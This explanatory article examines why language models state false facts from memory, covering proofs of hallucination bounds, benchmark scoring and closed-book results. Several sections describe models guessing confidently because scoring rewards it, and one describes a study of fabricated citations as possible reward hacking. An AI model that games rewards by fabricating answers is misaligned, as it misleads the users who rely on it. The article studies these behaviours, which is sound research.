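# Why Reasoning AI Agents Make Factual Errors When They Do Not Look Things Up

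## What counts as a factual error from memory

Large language models are computer programs that write text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. They can answer many factual questions without consulting a source, but some of their answers are false. Researchers use the term *hallucination* for a plausible false statement that a model presents as fact. Models make these errors even when they reason at length before answering, and even when they could have searched the web.

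On 11 November 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked three chatbots, "What does PGGB stand for?" (*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, 2026). ChatGPT, running GPT-5, replied that the meaning depended on context, but that one of the most common was "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth". Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund", supposedly a fund traded on the New York Stock Exchange, though its initials do not match. DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three expansions are made up. PGGB stands for PanGenome Graph Builder, the software behind *Building pangenome graphs* (2024), which aligns many genomes with one another and builds a graph from them.

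None of the three chatbots searched the web. Kalai and colleagues do not specify for each one whether search was unavailable or just unused. None of the replies included an admission of ignorance or a question about where the questioner had seen the abbreviation. ChatGPT's remark about context would have been a decent answer if it had ended with a question.

### Memory, reasoning and tools

A language model's training begins with pretraining, in which it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text. The training process repeatedly adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its predictions, to make the predictions more accurate. The model has no table of facts with a row for PGGB. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that the training text has no labels marking statements as true or false, so the model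 sees only examples of fluent writing.

Training makes a model more likely to continue a text in some ways than in others. After "the capital of France is", the weights make "Paris" overwhelmingly likely, and in that sense the model has stored the fact. Facts stored this way are its *parametric knowledge* (the weights are also called parameters), and a *closed-book answer* is one that draws on nothing else. The model generates text by the same process when it has no relevant fact stored, so it still produces a continuation, and a made-up expansion of PGGB reads as smoothly as the real one. "I don't know" is also a possible continuation, but predicting text doesn't guarantee that it will appear when it should.

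Many current models write a *reasoning trace*, or working text, before the final answer. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) calls this "thinking", and uses the term both for models built to produce such text and for ordinary models prompted to work step by step. A trace gives the model more computation for the question but adds no outside information, because every word comes from the same weights. DeepSeek came up with the Perfect Guard Group Buy while its reasoning mode, DeepThink, was on.

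A model gets outside information through a *tool call*. It writes a structured request, such as the name of a search tool and a query. The software around the model runs the search and adds the results to the text the model is working from, and the model continues writing. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* defines an *agent* as a system in which the model itself directs the process and chooses its tools, typically in a loop where the result of one step informs the next. In a workflow, by contrast, a programmer fixes the path in advance. This difference matters for factual errors because a programmer can build a workflow that searches before every answer, whereas in an agent the model usually decides whether to search and can fail to do so.

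The same false sentence can come from different situations. A model may have no search tool, as when someone runs it on a computer with no connection. A tester may also withhold the tools on purpose. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) put 6,000 questions on 42 topics to models without tools or background text, in order to measure recall itself. In other cases, the model has a search tool but does not use it. Without a tool, the only alternative to a closed-book answer is an *abstention*, a response that declines to answer or admits that the model does not know. With a tool, the model could also have searched. A poor score on a test without tools therefore does not show how often the same model would make errors in a product that has search. The score does give some information about how well the model judges its own limits, and Jackson and colleagues argue that poor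 judgement of those limits leads models both to call tools they do not need and to ignore tools they do need.

Memory still matters when a model can search. Jackson and colleagues note that the model has to understand the context and acronyms in a request before it can search efficiently.

### Four sources of a wrong answer

When a model answers incorrectly without looking anything up, the error can come from a fact it never learned, a fact it learned but did not recall, a mistake in reasoning or calculation, or a falsehood in its training data.

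Birthdays are the standard example of facts a model never learned. OpenAI asked a widely used chatbot for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the first author of the study that reports the three chatbots' replies about PGGB, and got three different dates, all wrong. The title of his doctoral dissertation also came back in three wrong versions. No pattern in language connects a name to a date, so a model that has not met the date, or has met it only once in passing, has little to go on. (Kalai and colleagues prove that pretraining pushes models towards guessing on facts of this sort.)

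A *recall failure* is a wrong answer, or an abstention, on a fact that the model has stored and can produce under other conditions. In an example from Calderon and colleagues, a model may correctly answer where Oasis played their first gig (the Boardwalk club) but fail when asked which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk. To separate such cases from missing knowledge, they give the model a Wikipedia passage that stops just before the key name. They count the fact as *encoded*, meaning stored in the weights, if the model usually supplies the name, either by continuing the passage or by answering a question placed at the end of it. They count it as *known* only if the model also usually answers each of four separate questions about it, two in each direction. A fact that is encoded but not known, even with thinking switched on, is a recall failure.

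On that test GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of 2,150 facts, so missing storage can explain only a small part of their errors there. The share may be lower for other facts, because the test uses Wikipedia, whose fairly prominent facts developers are likely to include in training. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (Sok, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler test, which supplies the first token of the right answer and lets the model finish. This corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors on English questions with longer answers. The hint gives away part of the answer, so the paper calls such errors "cue-recoverable" until further tests show that the model had the fact.

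The three PGGB replies alone don't show whether the models had never learned the name or had failed to recall it. A paper describing the software was public a year before the test, so the name may well have been in the training text.

A model can make reasoning and calculation errors even when it has all the facts right. Kalai and colleagues use letter counting as their example. A model handles text as tokens, which often cover several letters each, so its input does not directly show how many times a letter occurs in a word. In a more ordinary case, a model may recall the years of someone's birth and death correctly and then subtract them wrongly. A web search is the wrong remedy for such errors, and calling a calculator or running a few lines of code would work better.

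False training data cause a different kind of error, in which the model accurately recalls something untrue. If a popular myth appears often enough in the data, the model will repeat it. Kalai and colleagues accept that falsehoods in the data cause some hallucinations, but they find that models would tend to make errors even if the data were error-free, so cleaning up the text would not be enough. Checking the model's own confidence helps least with a repeated myth, because everything the model has stored supports the wrong answer. Only consulting a better source is likely to catch the error.

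### The decision to answer

None of these failures forces a model to state something false. When it didn't know a birthday, it could have abstained or searched. It could have looked up the club in the Boardwalk question and run a program to count the letters. Where it had a search tool, it could also have checked the popular myth. In each case, the model answered instead. "Decision" is a convenient word for this step, but here it means only that the model produced one of several available kinds of output, without implying that it deliberated.

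A model can change how often it answers without any change in what it knows. Kalai and colleagues ran GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. Given only the questions, the model got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and abstained on the remaining 63.2%. They then added instructions saying that abstaining would score nothing and that the model should make its best guess. Abstentions fell to 1.5%, while right answers rose to 21.8% and wrong answers to 76.7%. The weights were identical in both runs, so the model had learned no new facts. On net, fewer than one in ten of the extra answers were right, which suggests that the model had mostly abstained on questions it would have got wrong.

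A factual error is a behaviour, which makes it different from a limit of capability. A chatbot that replied "I don't know" to the PGGB question would have the same knowledge gap as one that invented a fund, but it would have made no factual error. The two problems also need different fixes. More training data or a larger model may fill a gap, while the habit of answering despite the gap depends on how well the model tracks its *knowledge boundary*, the line between questions it can answer reliably from memory and those it cannot, and on how it responds when it reaches that line.

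A model doesn't necessarily need to know a lot to recognize what it doesn't know. In OpenAI's example, a small model that knows no Māori can decline to answer a question in Māori, but a model that knows some has to work out how far to trust itself. OpenAI argues that *calibration*, the agreement between how confident a model is and how often it is correct, takes much less computation than accuracy. The argument is weakest when the training data is false, because a model may then have good reason to be confident and still be wrong. Calling that error a bad decision seems a little harsh if the model had no way to check.

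Answering without knowledge is not lying either, at least on the usual definition, which requires the speaker to believe the statement is false. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (Li and Du, 2026) uses the term *confabulation* for an answer that a model gives without enough knowledge to support it. Such answers tend to be arbitrary, so the model may give an incompatible answer when someone repeats the question. Li and Du take this as a sign that the model has no stable belief. The chatbot that gave three dates for Kalai's birthday seems to have had no belief about the date, whereas someone who lies about a birthday normally knows the real one.

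Recall failures seem harder to reconcile with this view, because the right answer is stored in the model's weights. But a person who has a name on the tip of their tongue and says the wrong one is not lying. Sok and colleagues draw the same analogy with human memory, without claiming that the mechanisms are shared. A model trained on a myth may repeat it identically every time, without the inconsistency that Li and Du look for, but it is still sincerely mistaken, in so far as "sincerely" applies to a model. Models may still lie sometimes. For example, a model might be lying if it stated something its own reasoning trace had just rejected, and that would need a different explanation.

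### Measuring knowledge and reliability separately

If knowing an answer is separate from deciding to give one, a single score cannot describe both. Suppose two models take the same 100-question test without tools. Model A gets 60 right and 36 wrong, and abstains on 4. Model B gets 50 right and 10 wrong, and abstains on 40.

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: right answers ÷ all questions | 60/100 = 60% | 50/100 = 50% |
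| Error share: wrong answers ÷ all questions | 36/100 = 36% | 10/100 = 10% |
| Hallucination rate: wrong answers ÷ questions not answered correctly | 36/40 = 90% | 10/50 = 20% |
| Right minus wrong | 60 − 36 = 24 | 50 − 10 = 40 |

Model A gets more questions right than Model B but is less reliable. The *hallucination rate* isolates the decision to answer by taking only the questions a model failed to get right and measuring how often it gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining. Model A did so nine times out of ten. A user would also notice that only 60 of A's 96 answers are correct (62.5%), compared with 50 of B's 60 (about 83%).

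Which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If each wrong answer cancels *L* right answers, A scores 60 − 36*L* and B scores 50 − 10*L*, so A scores higher only when *L* is below 10/26, or about 0.38. *L* may be that low in a pub quiz, but that is hard to believe for medicine or law. Plain accuracy sets *L* to zero, and "right minus wrong" sets it to one.

The formulas in the table follow Jackson and colleagues, who also count partly correct answers among the questions a model did not get right (the example has none). Other publications use the same terms for different quantities. OpenAI, for example, uses "hallucination rate" to mean the error share. Its published comparison on SimpleQA resembles the one between models A and B but is more extreme. o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong and abstained on 1%, while gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong and abstained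 on 52%. By the table's definition, their hallucination rates are about 99% and 33%, although their accuracy differs by only two points.

Among the models of late 2026, the top performer still depends on the measure. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version of the benchmark by Jackson and colleagues, Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, at 79%, and the highest "right minus wrong" score, at 67. Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, is close behind at 8%, much as OpenAI's Māori example would suggest. However, a low hallucination rate doesn't prove that a model is useful. A model that abstained from every question would have a hallucination rate of zero and a "right minus wrong" score of zero. Jackson and colleagues concede that the latter score would have placed it fourth out of 36 in the original 2025 test.

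## Mathematical arguments for why models guess

The most developed mathematical account of why models guess has two parts. The first is that pretraining leads a model to make up facts that its training text does not support. The second is that most of the tests developers use to compare models give more credit for a lucky guess than for an abstention. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) gave the first version of the pretraining argument. OpenAI's preprint of September 2025 extended it to questions and abstentions and added the argument about tests. Kalai and colleagues published the revised theory in *Nature* in April 2026.

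Kalai and Vempala use the example of a sentence about a woman who had a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday. A phone keyboard that suggests "sandwich" after "tuna" is working well. But a program that wrote whole sentences of this kind would nearly always write false ones, because far more of them are plausible than true. Pretraining rewards models for predicting the next word well, as the keyboard does, and Kalai and Vempala calculate how many false statements result.

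### From judging statements to generating them

The central proof compares producing valid statements with recognizing them. A model that cannot tell true birthdays from false ones will also produce false ones, and the proof quantifies how many.

Kalai and colleagues take a finite collection of plausible texts, each either valid or false. They assume that the training text contains no falsehoods, so bad data cannot cause any errors. They then set up a quiz in which half of the items come from the same distribution as the training text and the other half are false texts picked at random. The model classifies an item as valid if it gives the item a probability above a threshold of 1 divided by the number of false texts. Any language model can serve as a classifier in this way, since all of them assign probabilities to texts.

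Theorem 1 of the *Nature* paper links the quiz to the errors that the model makes when it writes:

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − (valid texts ÷ false texts) − δ

For example, suppose the only texts are 365 statements about one person's birthday, one for each date, and the model was not trained on the true one. It assigns each statement a probability of 1/365. The threshold is 1/364, so every statement, including the true one, falls just below it.

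| Term | Meaning | Value for the unknown birthday |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | Probability that a text the model writes is false | 364/365 |
| Misclassification rate | Share of quiz items the model judges wrongly | 1/2 (it rejects every true item and every false one) |
| Valid texts ÷ false texts | A correction that is small when there are many ways to be wrong | 1/364 |
| δ (delta) | Miscalibration: the gap between the total probability that the model gives to texts above the threshold and the share of those texts in the training distribution | 0 (no text is above the threshold) |

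The theorem guarantees an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The actual rate is also 99.7%, so the bound is almost exact in this case.

The proof treats texts above and below the threshold separately. Let K be the number of false texts. Each false text above the threshold adds 1/(2K) to the misclassification rate, because false texts make up half the quiz and are all equally likely to appear. The model generates that text with probability greater than 1/K, so the text adds at least twice as much to the generation error rate. Below the threshold, the quiz mistakes are true texts that the model rates too low. A calibrated model gives the texts below the threshold about as much total probability as they have in the training distribution, and δ covers any shortfall. True texts can take up only a little of that probability, since each gets at most 1/K, so the rest goes to false texts.

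The argument therefore depends on δ being small, and pretraining tends to make it small. The training process penalizes a model for giving a low probability to text that actually occurs. If the texts that a model rates highly took up more of its probability than their share of the data, scaling them down would reduce the penalty. OpenAI's preprint reprints a check of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, in which the pretrained model was well calibrated and the version after reinforcement learning was less so. (The theorem needs only a weak kind of calibration, at a single threshold.)

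The bound does not guarantee errors when a model is badly calibrated. Suppose "I don't know" is added to the valid texts in the birthday example, and the training text always gives the date. A model that always abstained would make no errors, but its δ would be 1 and the bound would drop below zero. Bad calibration alone does not prevent errors, though. A model that put all its probability on one wrong date would also have a δ of 1, and it would be wrong every time. To reduce errors, later training has to break calibration by moving probability from guesses to abstentions.

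### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and colleagues describe facts without a pattern, such as birthdays, with an idealized model in which each question has one right answer, chosen at random from a fixed set and unrelated to the answers to other questions. Each training item either gives the right answer or abstains. The *singleton rate* is the number of questions that the training data answer exactly once, divided by the total number of training items, N. Their Theorem 3 gives a bound that holds with a probability of at least 99%:

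error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2 ÷ (wrong answers per question) − (35 + 6 ln N) ÷ √N − δ

Suppose the singleton rate is 0.20, there are 100 million training items, each birthday has 364 wrong dates, and the model is perfectly calibrated. The natural logarithm of 100 million is about 18.42, so the bound is

0.20 − 2/364 − (35 + 6 × 18.42)/10,000 − 0 ≈ 0.20 − 0.0055 − 0.0146 ≈ 0.18

At least 18% of the model's responses are therefore wrong dates. This error share counts abstentions as responses. With less data, the lower bound falls to about 8% for a million items, and for 10,000 items it is negative and so gives no information.

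The singleton rate, the share of facts seen only once in training, predicts errors even though a model could memorize those facts, because it also indicates how much the training data left out. This follows from an estimate that Alan Turing devised for how much of a population a sample has missed. If a fifth of a birdwatcher's sightings are of species seen just once, then roughly a fifth of future sightings will be of species not yet on the list. Likewise, the singleton rate estimates how many future questions will be about facts missing from the training data, and the theorem predicts errors on those questions.

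In the supplement to the paper, Kalai and colleagues prove the bound by noting that training cannot depend on dates missing from the data, so those dates can be treated as if they were drawn at random after training. No classifier can then do better than chance on them, so it misclassifies half. The bound doubles that half, which gives the whole unseen share. They also construct a calibrated learner that comes close to the bound. It memorizes every date in its training data, even those that appear only once. For other dates, it abstains as often as in the training text and otherwise guesses at random. In the worked example, its error rate would be at most about 0.201. A real network may well forget a date that appeared only once, and would then make more errors.

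The singleton rate is a share of training items, not of people. If 80 of 100 items are about Einstein's birthday and the other 20 are each about a different obscure person, the singleton rate is 0.20, even though 20 of the 21 people appear only once. The theorem assumes that users' questions have the same mix as the training data, so users who ask mainly about obscure people should expect many more errors than they would estimate from the singleton rate.

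Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship in small models by controlling how often each fact appeared in training. Some were bigram models, which predict each entry from the one before it, trained on 10,000 film records that listed two actors, a title, a director, a genre and a year. As the share of facts that appeared only once went from 0% to 100%, false records rose from about 0% to about 50% of the models' output. The theory allows this smaller rise because miscalibration rose too. Miao and Kearns then made models deliberately overconfident about some facts by repeating as little as 5% of the training examples. This cut false output by up to 40%, and the reduction was statistically significant in six of the eight configurations tested.

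These results support the direction the theory predicts, but they don't give a formula for commercial models, because the coefficients varied considerably between the models tested. The published paper lists its reviewers as "A.K., OpenAI" and "S.S.V., Georgia Institute of Technology". These initials and employers match those of Kalai and Vempala, so the review was hardly independent.

### When a guess pays

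Pretraining explains where guesses come from, but developers then train models further, partly to get rid of those guesses. In a talk on the OpenAI preprint, co-author Santosh Vempala said that this later training could in principle eliminate hallucination. He and his colleagues attribute the remaining hallucinations to the way people mark tests.

Suppose a right answer scores 1, an abstention scores 0 and a wrong answer loses L points. If a model's answer has a probability p of being right, its expected score is p − (1 − p)L, which is above zero only when p is greater than L/(1 + L). When a wrong answer loses three points, the threshold is 3/4. An answer with a 60% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so the model scores better on average by abstaining. The same answer is worth giving if a wrong answer loses less than 1.5 points.

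| Penalty for an error (L) | Chance of being right needed to justify an answer | Expected score at a 60% chance | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain accuracy) | Above 0% | 0.6 | Answer |
| 1 | Above 50% | 0.2 | Answer |
| 3 | Above 75% | −0.6 | Abstain |
| 9 | Above 90% | −3.0 | Abstain |

The preprint gives the penalty for the 75% threshold as 2, but its formula gives 3. Partial credit for abstaining has the same effect as a penalty. If "I don't know" earns 0.75 of a point and wrong answers earn zero, the threshold is again 75%.

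Under plain accuracy, L is zero, so any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than an abstention. Suppose a model with no information about 1,000 people's birthdays guesses all of them. It will get about three right and 997 wrong. Because the test counts only right answers, the model will rank above an otherwise identical one that abstains every time. Such a test also gives no credit for a careful partial answer, such as the preprint's example "Sometime in autumn", which may be all that a model has good grounds to say about a date.

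Scoring that rewards guessing can influence a language model through its developers' choices. Kalai and colleagues point out that developers use test scores throughout development, when they choose data, architectures and training methods. If a method makes a model abstain more, the model's accuracy will often fall, and the developers may drop the method. Search does not remove the incentive to guess. According to OpenAI's preprint, marking that does not penalise errors still favours a guess whenever a search fails to turn up a confident answer.

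The threshold is useful only if the model estimates p reasonably well. A model that treats its answers as 80% certain when only 60% are right will answer under a penalty of 3 and lose points. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the question, so that a test would also measure whether a model adjusts to it. They tried this on four models.

### How popular benchmarks treat "I don't know"

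Kalai and colleagues checked how common accuracy-only marking was among ten benchmarks used by four influential leaderboards in mid-2025. Nine mark each answer, or each part of one, as right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. They include GPQA (graduate-level science questions), two sets of competition mathematics problems, SWE-bench (2,294 real software issues to fix) and Humanity's Last Exam (2,500 expert-level questions).

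WildBench is the exception. It uses language models to grade replies to real users' requests on a scale from 1 to 10. But its instructions assign 3 or 4 to a reply that does not meaningfully help the user, and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with problems such as factual errors or hallucinations. An honest "I don't know" could therefore score lower than a reply with a made-up fact. Language models also grade some of the other benchmarks, and Kalai and colleagues warn that such graders sometimes mark long, incorrect answers as right.

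Humanity's Last Exam also reports a calibration error, which compares a model's stated confidence with its accuracy. Kalai and colleagues argue that this metric doesn't measure hallucination. A model that got every question wrong and stated 0% confidence each time would have a perfect calibration score.

The survey is good evidence that accuracy dominated the leaderboards of 2025, though its ten benchmarks were picked for their influence and are not a representative sample. Some tests already used other rules. HELM, which runs one of the four leaderboards, also has a safety leaderboard, where one test includes questions whose right answer is "unknown". More recent benchmarks such as AA-Omniscience subtract points for errors. It is less clear what abstaining should mean when the task is to repair a program or choose from four options. The survey also cannot show how much of any model's guessing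 the marking schemes caused.

### Where the theory fits less well

The pretraining theorems apply to calibrated models, but the chatbots people use have had later training that disturbs calibration. For these chatbots, the theorems explain where the tendency to guess comes from but not how many errors remain. The worked figure of 18% is a prediction for an idealized pretrained model, not for a current product.

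Many real facts also follow a partial pattern. A person's name may suggest a nationality, and a profession may narrow down a birth year, so a model can do better than chance on some facts it has never seen. Theorem 3 doesn't cover these cases. The general reduction does, but applying it requires measuring how well the model separates valid statements from false ones, which is harder than counting singletons.

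Neither theorem represents a reasoning trace, so the theory does not separately account for traces that help a model recall a fact or traces that lead it from doubt to a confident mistake. Theorem 1 applies to any set of output probabilities, including those for a reasoning model's final answers. However, the argument that δ should be small is based on pretraining, and δ may no longer be small in a model that later learned to write long traces through reinforcement learning.

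In Kalai and colleagues' argument, reasoning is relevant only to errors from *poor models*, meaning models that represent a task badly. Their example is a trigram model, an old type that predicts each word from the previous two. It should complete "She lost it and was completely out of" with "her mind", and the same sentence about a man with "his mind". Its prediction depends only on "out of" in both cases, so it must be wrong at least half the time, however much text it trains on. Counting letters is a more modern example. When OpenAI's researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company, spelled the word out in its reasoning trace and correctly found one. A trace can make up for a poor representation, but it can't supply a fact that was missing from the training data, such as a person's birthday.

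The poor-model category also has to include recall failures like those Calderon and colleagues found, since any fact a model has stored was in its training data.

Invented citations are an awkward case for the theory, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. Authors want people to notice their work, so a title usually appears in many places, such as personal web pages, publication indexes and other papers' reference lists. The singleton rate for references should therefore be low. Kalai and Vempala concluded in their earlier paper that there was no statistical reason for pretraining to produce fake references, yet these became one of the best-known kinds of hallucination. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the network is a poor model of the literature, and that a plain database of titles from the same training text would be more reliable. This explanation is plausible and is a good reason to look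 references up. But it also shows how hard the theory is to refute, because a lower bound is compatible with any number of extra errors, and nearly all of them can be attributed to a poor model after the fact.

Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, raises the related objection that Kalai and colleagues name both missing knowledge and bad incentives as causes but do not separate the two by experiment. Naboulsi tried to do so with 900 questions about US case law, scientific papers and medical literature. Some questions concerned real but little-cited works that a model was unlikely to have memorized, and others had no correct citation. If models fabricate only because they lack knowledge, they should behave similarly on both kinds of question. Naboulsi expected a difference if training has rewarded fabrication, because an honest answer to each kind would look different.

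Across twelve open-weight model versions, fabrication rose from 4.8% before post-training to 56.7% after. Asking for citations sharply increased fabrication in the post-trained versions but not in the base models, a difference of 47.8 percentage points. The increase from post-training was not concentrated where Naboulsi had predicted, and adding three more versions did not change this. Naboulsi's verdict on whether reward causes fabrication is "possibly, but not proven", because models that had only learned to follow instructions could behave the same way. Settling the question would require an experiment that changes the reward during training.

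### Is hallucination inevitable?

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) uses diagonalization to argue that no language model can ever be free of hallucination. The proof numbers a list of models, including every stage of their training, and a list of questions. It defines the correct answer to question 1 as something other than model 1's output, the correct answer to question 2 as something other than model 2's output, and so on, so every model on the list gets at least one question wrong. If the correct answer to each question must instead differ from the outputs of all the models up to that number, every model is wrong infinitely often.

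The proof is sound, but its result depends heavily on its definitions. Xu and colleagues count any departure from the single correct output as a hallucination, so "I don't know" is one too unless it is the correct output. They also choose the correct outputs so that the models will get them wrong. They argue that the result applies to the real world because the real world contains their formal one, but the proof doesn't connect these specially built questions to questions about birthdays or abbreviations.

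OpenAI's preprint gives a simple counterexample to the claim that hallucination is inevitable. A program could answer a fixed list of questions (such as the chemical symbol for gold), use a calculator for sums such as 3 + 8, and reply "I don't know" to everything else. It would never hallucinate. The preprint concludes that hallucination is inevitable "only for base models", meaning models fresh from pretraining. That is slightly too strong, since the theorem applies only to calibrated base models. Kalai and Vempala had already warned readers not to conclude from their result that hallucination is inevitable, despite their paper's title.

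Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the diagonal argument and prove a slightly stronger version of it, but show that it has little practical force because an infinite set of failures can still be extremely rare. A model that failed only on questions over a million characters long would fail on infinitely many questions, and most users would never notice. Suzuki and colleagues prove that a suitable training method and enough good data can bring the probability of a hallucination arbitrarily close to zero. The amount of data needed may be very large, however. Kalai and Vempala note that in many kinds of data a constant fraction of items appears just once, no matter how large the collection grows. The data required for facts like these may never exist.

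Some limits remain even when a system is allowed to abstain. A system can avoid false answers by abstaining on everything, so Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability*, considers how much it can answer without ever being wrong. Take a formal theory of arithmetic rich enough for Gödel's incompleteness results to apply. No program that always responds can answer "yes" to every provable statement and "no" to every refutable one, even if it may abstain on all the others. A program that always responds and never makes a mistake must therefore abstain on some statements the theory can prove or refute. This limit does not apply to simpler theories, such as arithmetic with addition only. Imamura does not offer the result as an estimate of real error rates, and looking up what PGGB stands for is not an undecidable problem.

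Other critics reject the emphasis on incentives altogether. *Incentives or Ontology?* (Ackermann and Emanuilov, 2025) argues that hallucination is built into the transformer, the network design behind most language models. Ackermann and Emanuilov say a transformer continues patterns of words and has no internal sign of whether it has learned a given fact, so rewarding abstention can't teach it when to abstain. As evidence, they report that no false answers got through when they used their "Licensing Oracle", an outside program that checks each claim against a structured store of facts and forces an abstention if the claim fails.

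The oracle shows that an outside check can work where the store covers the question, but not that nothing else can. Ackermann and Emanuilov also present the opposing theory as one about incentives alone, although half of it is about pretraining and doesn't depend on transformers. They are right that an abstention is generated text like any other, but abstaining is still useful if a model does it mainly on questions it would otherwise get wrong. GPT-5-mini's results with and without instructions to guess suggest that it does so to some extent.

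*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) combines the two positions, arguing that fundamental limits and flawed data set a minimum rate of hallucination, which marking schemes then raise. That seems closer to the evidence than either position alone, provided the minimum applies only to systems that have to answer. For a system that can abstain, the proofs limit how many questions it can answer correctly, but they do not show that it must state anything false.

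## Benchmark results without search tools

The proofs do not show how often current models state something false when they could have abstained. Closed-book benchmarks measure this. Their results are also relevant to the common explanation that models hallucinate because they are not yet capable enough. If that were the whole explanation, models with equal knowledge would make about the same number of errors, and the most knowledgeable models would be the least likely to guess.

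### SimpleQA and SimpleQA Verified

OpenAI released SimpleQA in 2024. Each question has one short answer that should not change over time, and OpenAI favoured questions that GPT-4 got wrong. A language model compares each reply with a reference answer and marks it correct, incorrect or not attempted. Because the questions are deliberately hard, the scores don't estimate how often a model makes mistakes in ordinary use.

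SimpleQA Verified, which Google researchers released in 2025, is a corrected selection of 1,000 of these questions. The researchers removed near-duplicates, balanced the topics, dealt with wrong reference answers and revised the grader's instructions. The corrections matter most when two models are only a few points apart, because mistakes in the original set could determine which ranks higher.

Both tests summarize a model's results with an F-score, the harmonic mean of its accuracy on all questions and its accuracy on the questions it attempted. If *c* is the share of all questions answered correctly and *a* is the share attempted, the F-score is 2*c*/(1 + *a*). Answering one more question raises the expected score if the chance of being right is more than half the current score. A model with an F-score of 0.30 therefore gains on average from any guess with more than a 15% chance of being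 right, whereas the chance would have to be above 50% if the score were right answers minus wrong answers.

The table compares OpenAI's figures for o4-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini with results from the two runs in which Kalai and colleagues changed GPT-5-mini's instructions. GPT-5-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini appear to be the same model. The last two columns are calculated from the others.

| Model and instructions | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right among answers given | F-score (× 100) |
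|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24% | 24 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 46% | 30 |
| GPT-5-mini, questions only | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | 43% | 23 |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% | 22% | 22 |

For every 100 questions, o4-mini gave 51 more answers than the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini, with two more right and 49 more wrong. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses more than about 0.04 points (2/49), gpt-5-thinking-mini scores higher.

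The two models were trained separately and could differ for many reasons, but guessing is the most likely one. When Kalai and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to guess, its results were almost the same as o4-mini's (bottom row). The models' accuracy differs by only two points, so they seem to know about the same number of SimpleQA answers, and lack of capability can't explain the 49-point gap in their error rates. Nearly all of o4-mini's extra errors come from answering questions when it could have abstained.

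Instructing GPT-5-mini to guess added 56 wrong answers per 100 questions but lowered its F-score by just over one point.

### Accuracy and guessing on AA-Omniscience

AA-Omniscience focuses on knowledge with economic value, while SimpleQA covers general trivia. Jackson and colleagues drew its questions from authoritative academic and industry sources in six fields: business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and a combined category for science, engineering and mathematics. Its main score is "right minus wrong" on a scale from −100 to 100. This was originally called the Omniscience Index and is now called the net score.

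Artificial Analysis, the company that runs the benchmark, says in its methodology that version 1.1, released in October 2026, has 3,000 questions, half as many as the original. The company removed questions that had become too easy and the 600 it had published, added new ones, and corrected those that were ambiguous or mistaken. Most models score lower on the new version because its questions are harder, so scores from the two versions are not comparable. GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, grades each reply as correct, incorrect, partly correct or not attempted.

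Some of the figures below come directly from the Artificial Analysis results page and the company's October article on Gemini 4 Carbon (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Those marked "about" are calculated from these.

| Model (reasoning setting) | Accuracy | Error share | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 79% | about 12% | about 57% | 67 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58% | about 5% | 11% | 54 |
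| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | about 65% | about 17% | 50% | 48 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48% | about 2% | 4% | 46 |

Among these four models, the more questions a model answers correctly, the more readily it guesses on the rest, which is the opposite of what the capability explanation predicts. GPT-6 Astra, whose hallucination rate is also 50%, likewise suggests that a strong model need not be cautious. Four models don't establish a general rule, though, and the comparison is not entirely fair to Fable 5.2. Its rate covers only the fifth of the test that it failed, which may include many questions where it is easy to acquire a mistaken belief, whereas Argon's covers about half.

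A higher hallucination rate can also be acceptable if it comes with enough additional correct answers. Carbon gives about 13 more answers than Argon per 100 questions, and about ten of them are right. By comparison, o4-mini's 51 extra answers on SimpleQA added only two correct ones. Carbon's hallucination rate is higher than Argon's partly because it attempts more questions that it can probably answer correctly, and its net score is eight points better. Carbon's hallucination rate is only 4% at its medium reasoning setting.

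A model's hallucination rate can rise when it learns a correct answer, and this affects strong models most. If, out of every hundred questions, Fable 5.2 learned the answer to one on which it now abstains, its errors would stay at 12, but the questions it fails to get right would drop from 21 to 20, so its hallucination rate would rise from 57% to 60%. Artificial Analysis's general Intelligence Index includes AA-Omniscience, giving accuracy a weight of 10% and one minus the hallucination rate a weight of 5%. With those weights, learning the answer would slightly lower Fable's index score. Including hallucination in a headline index answers the complaint that leaderboards reward only accuracy, but using the net score would be safer.

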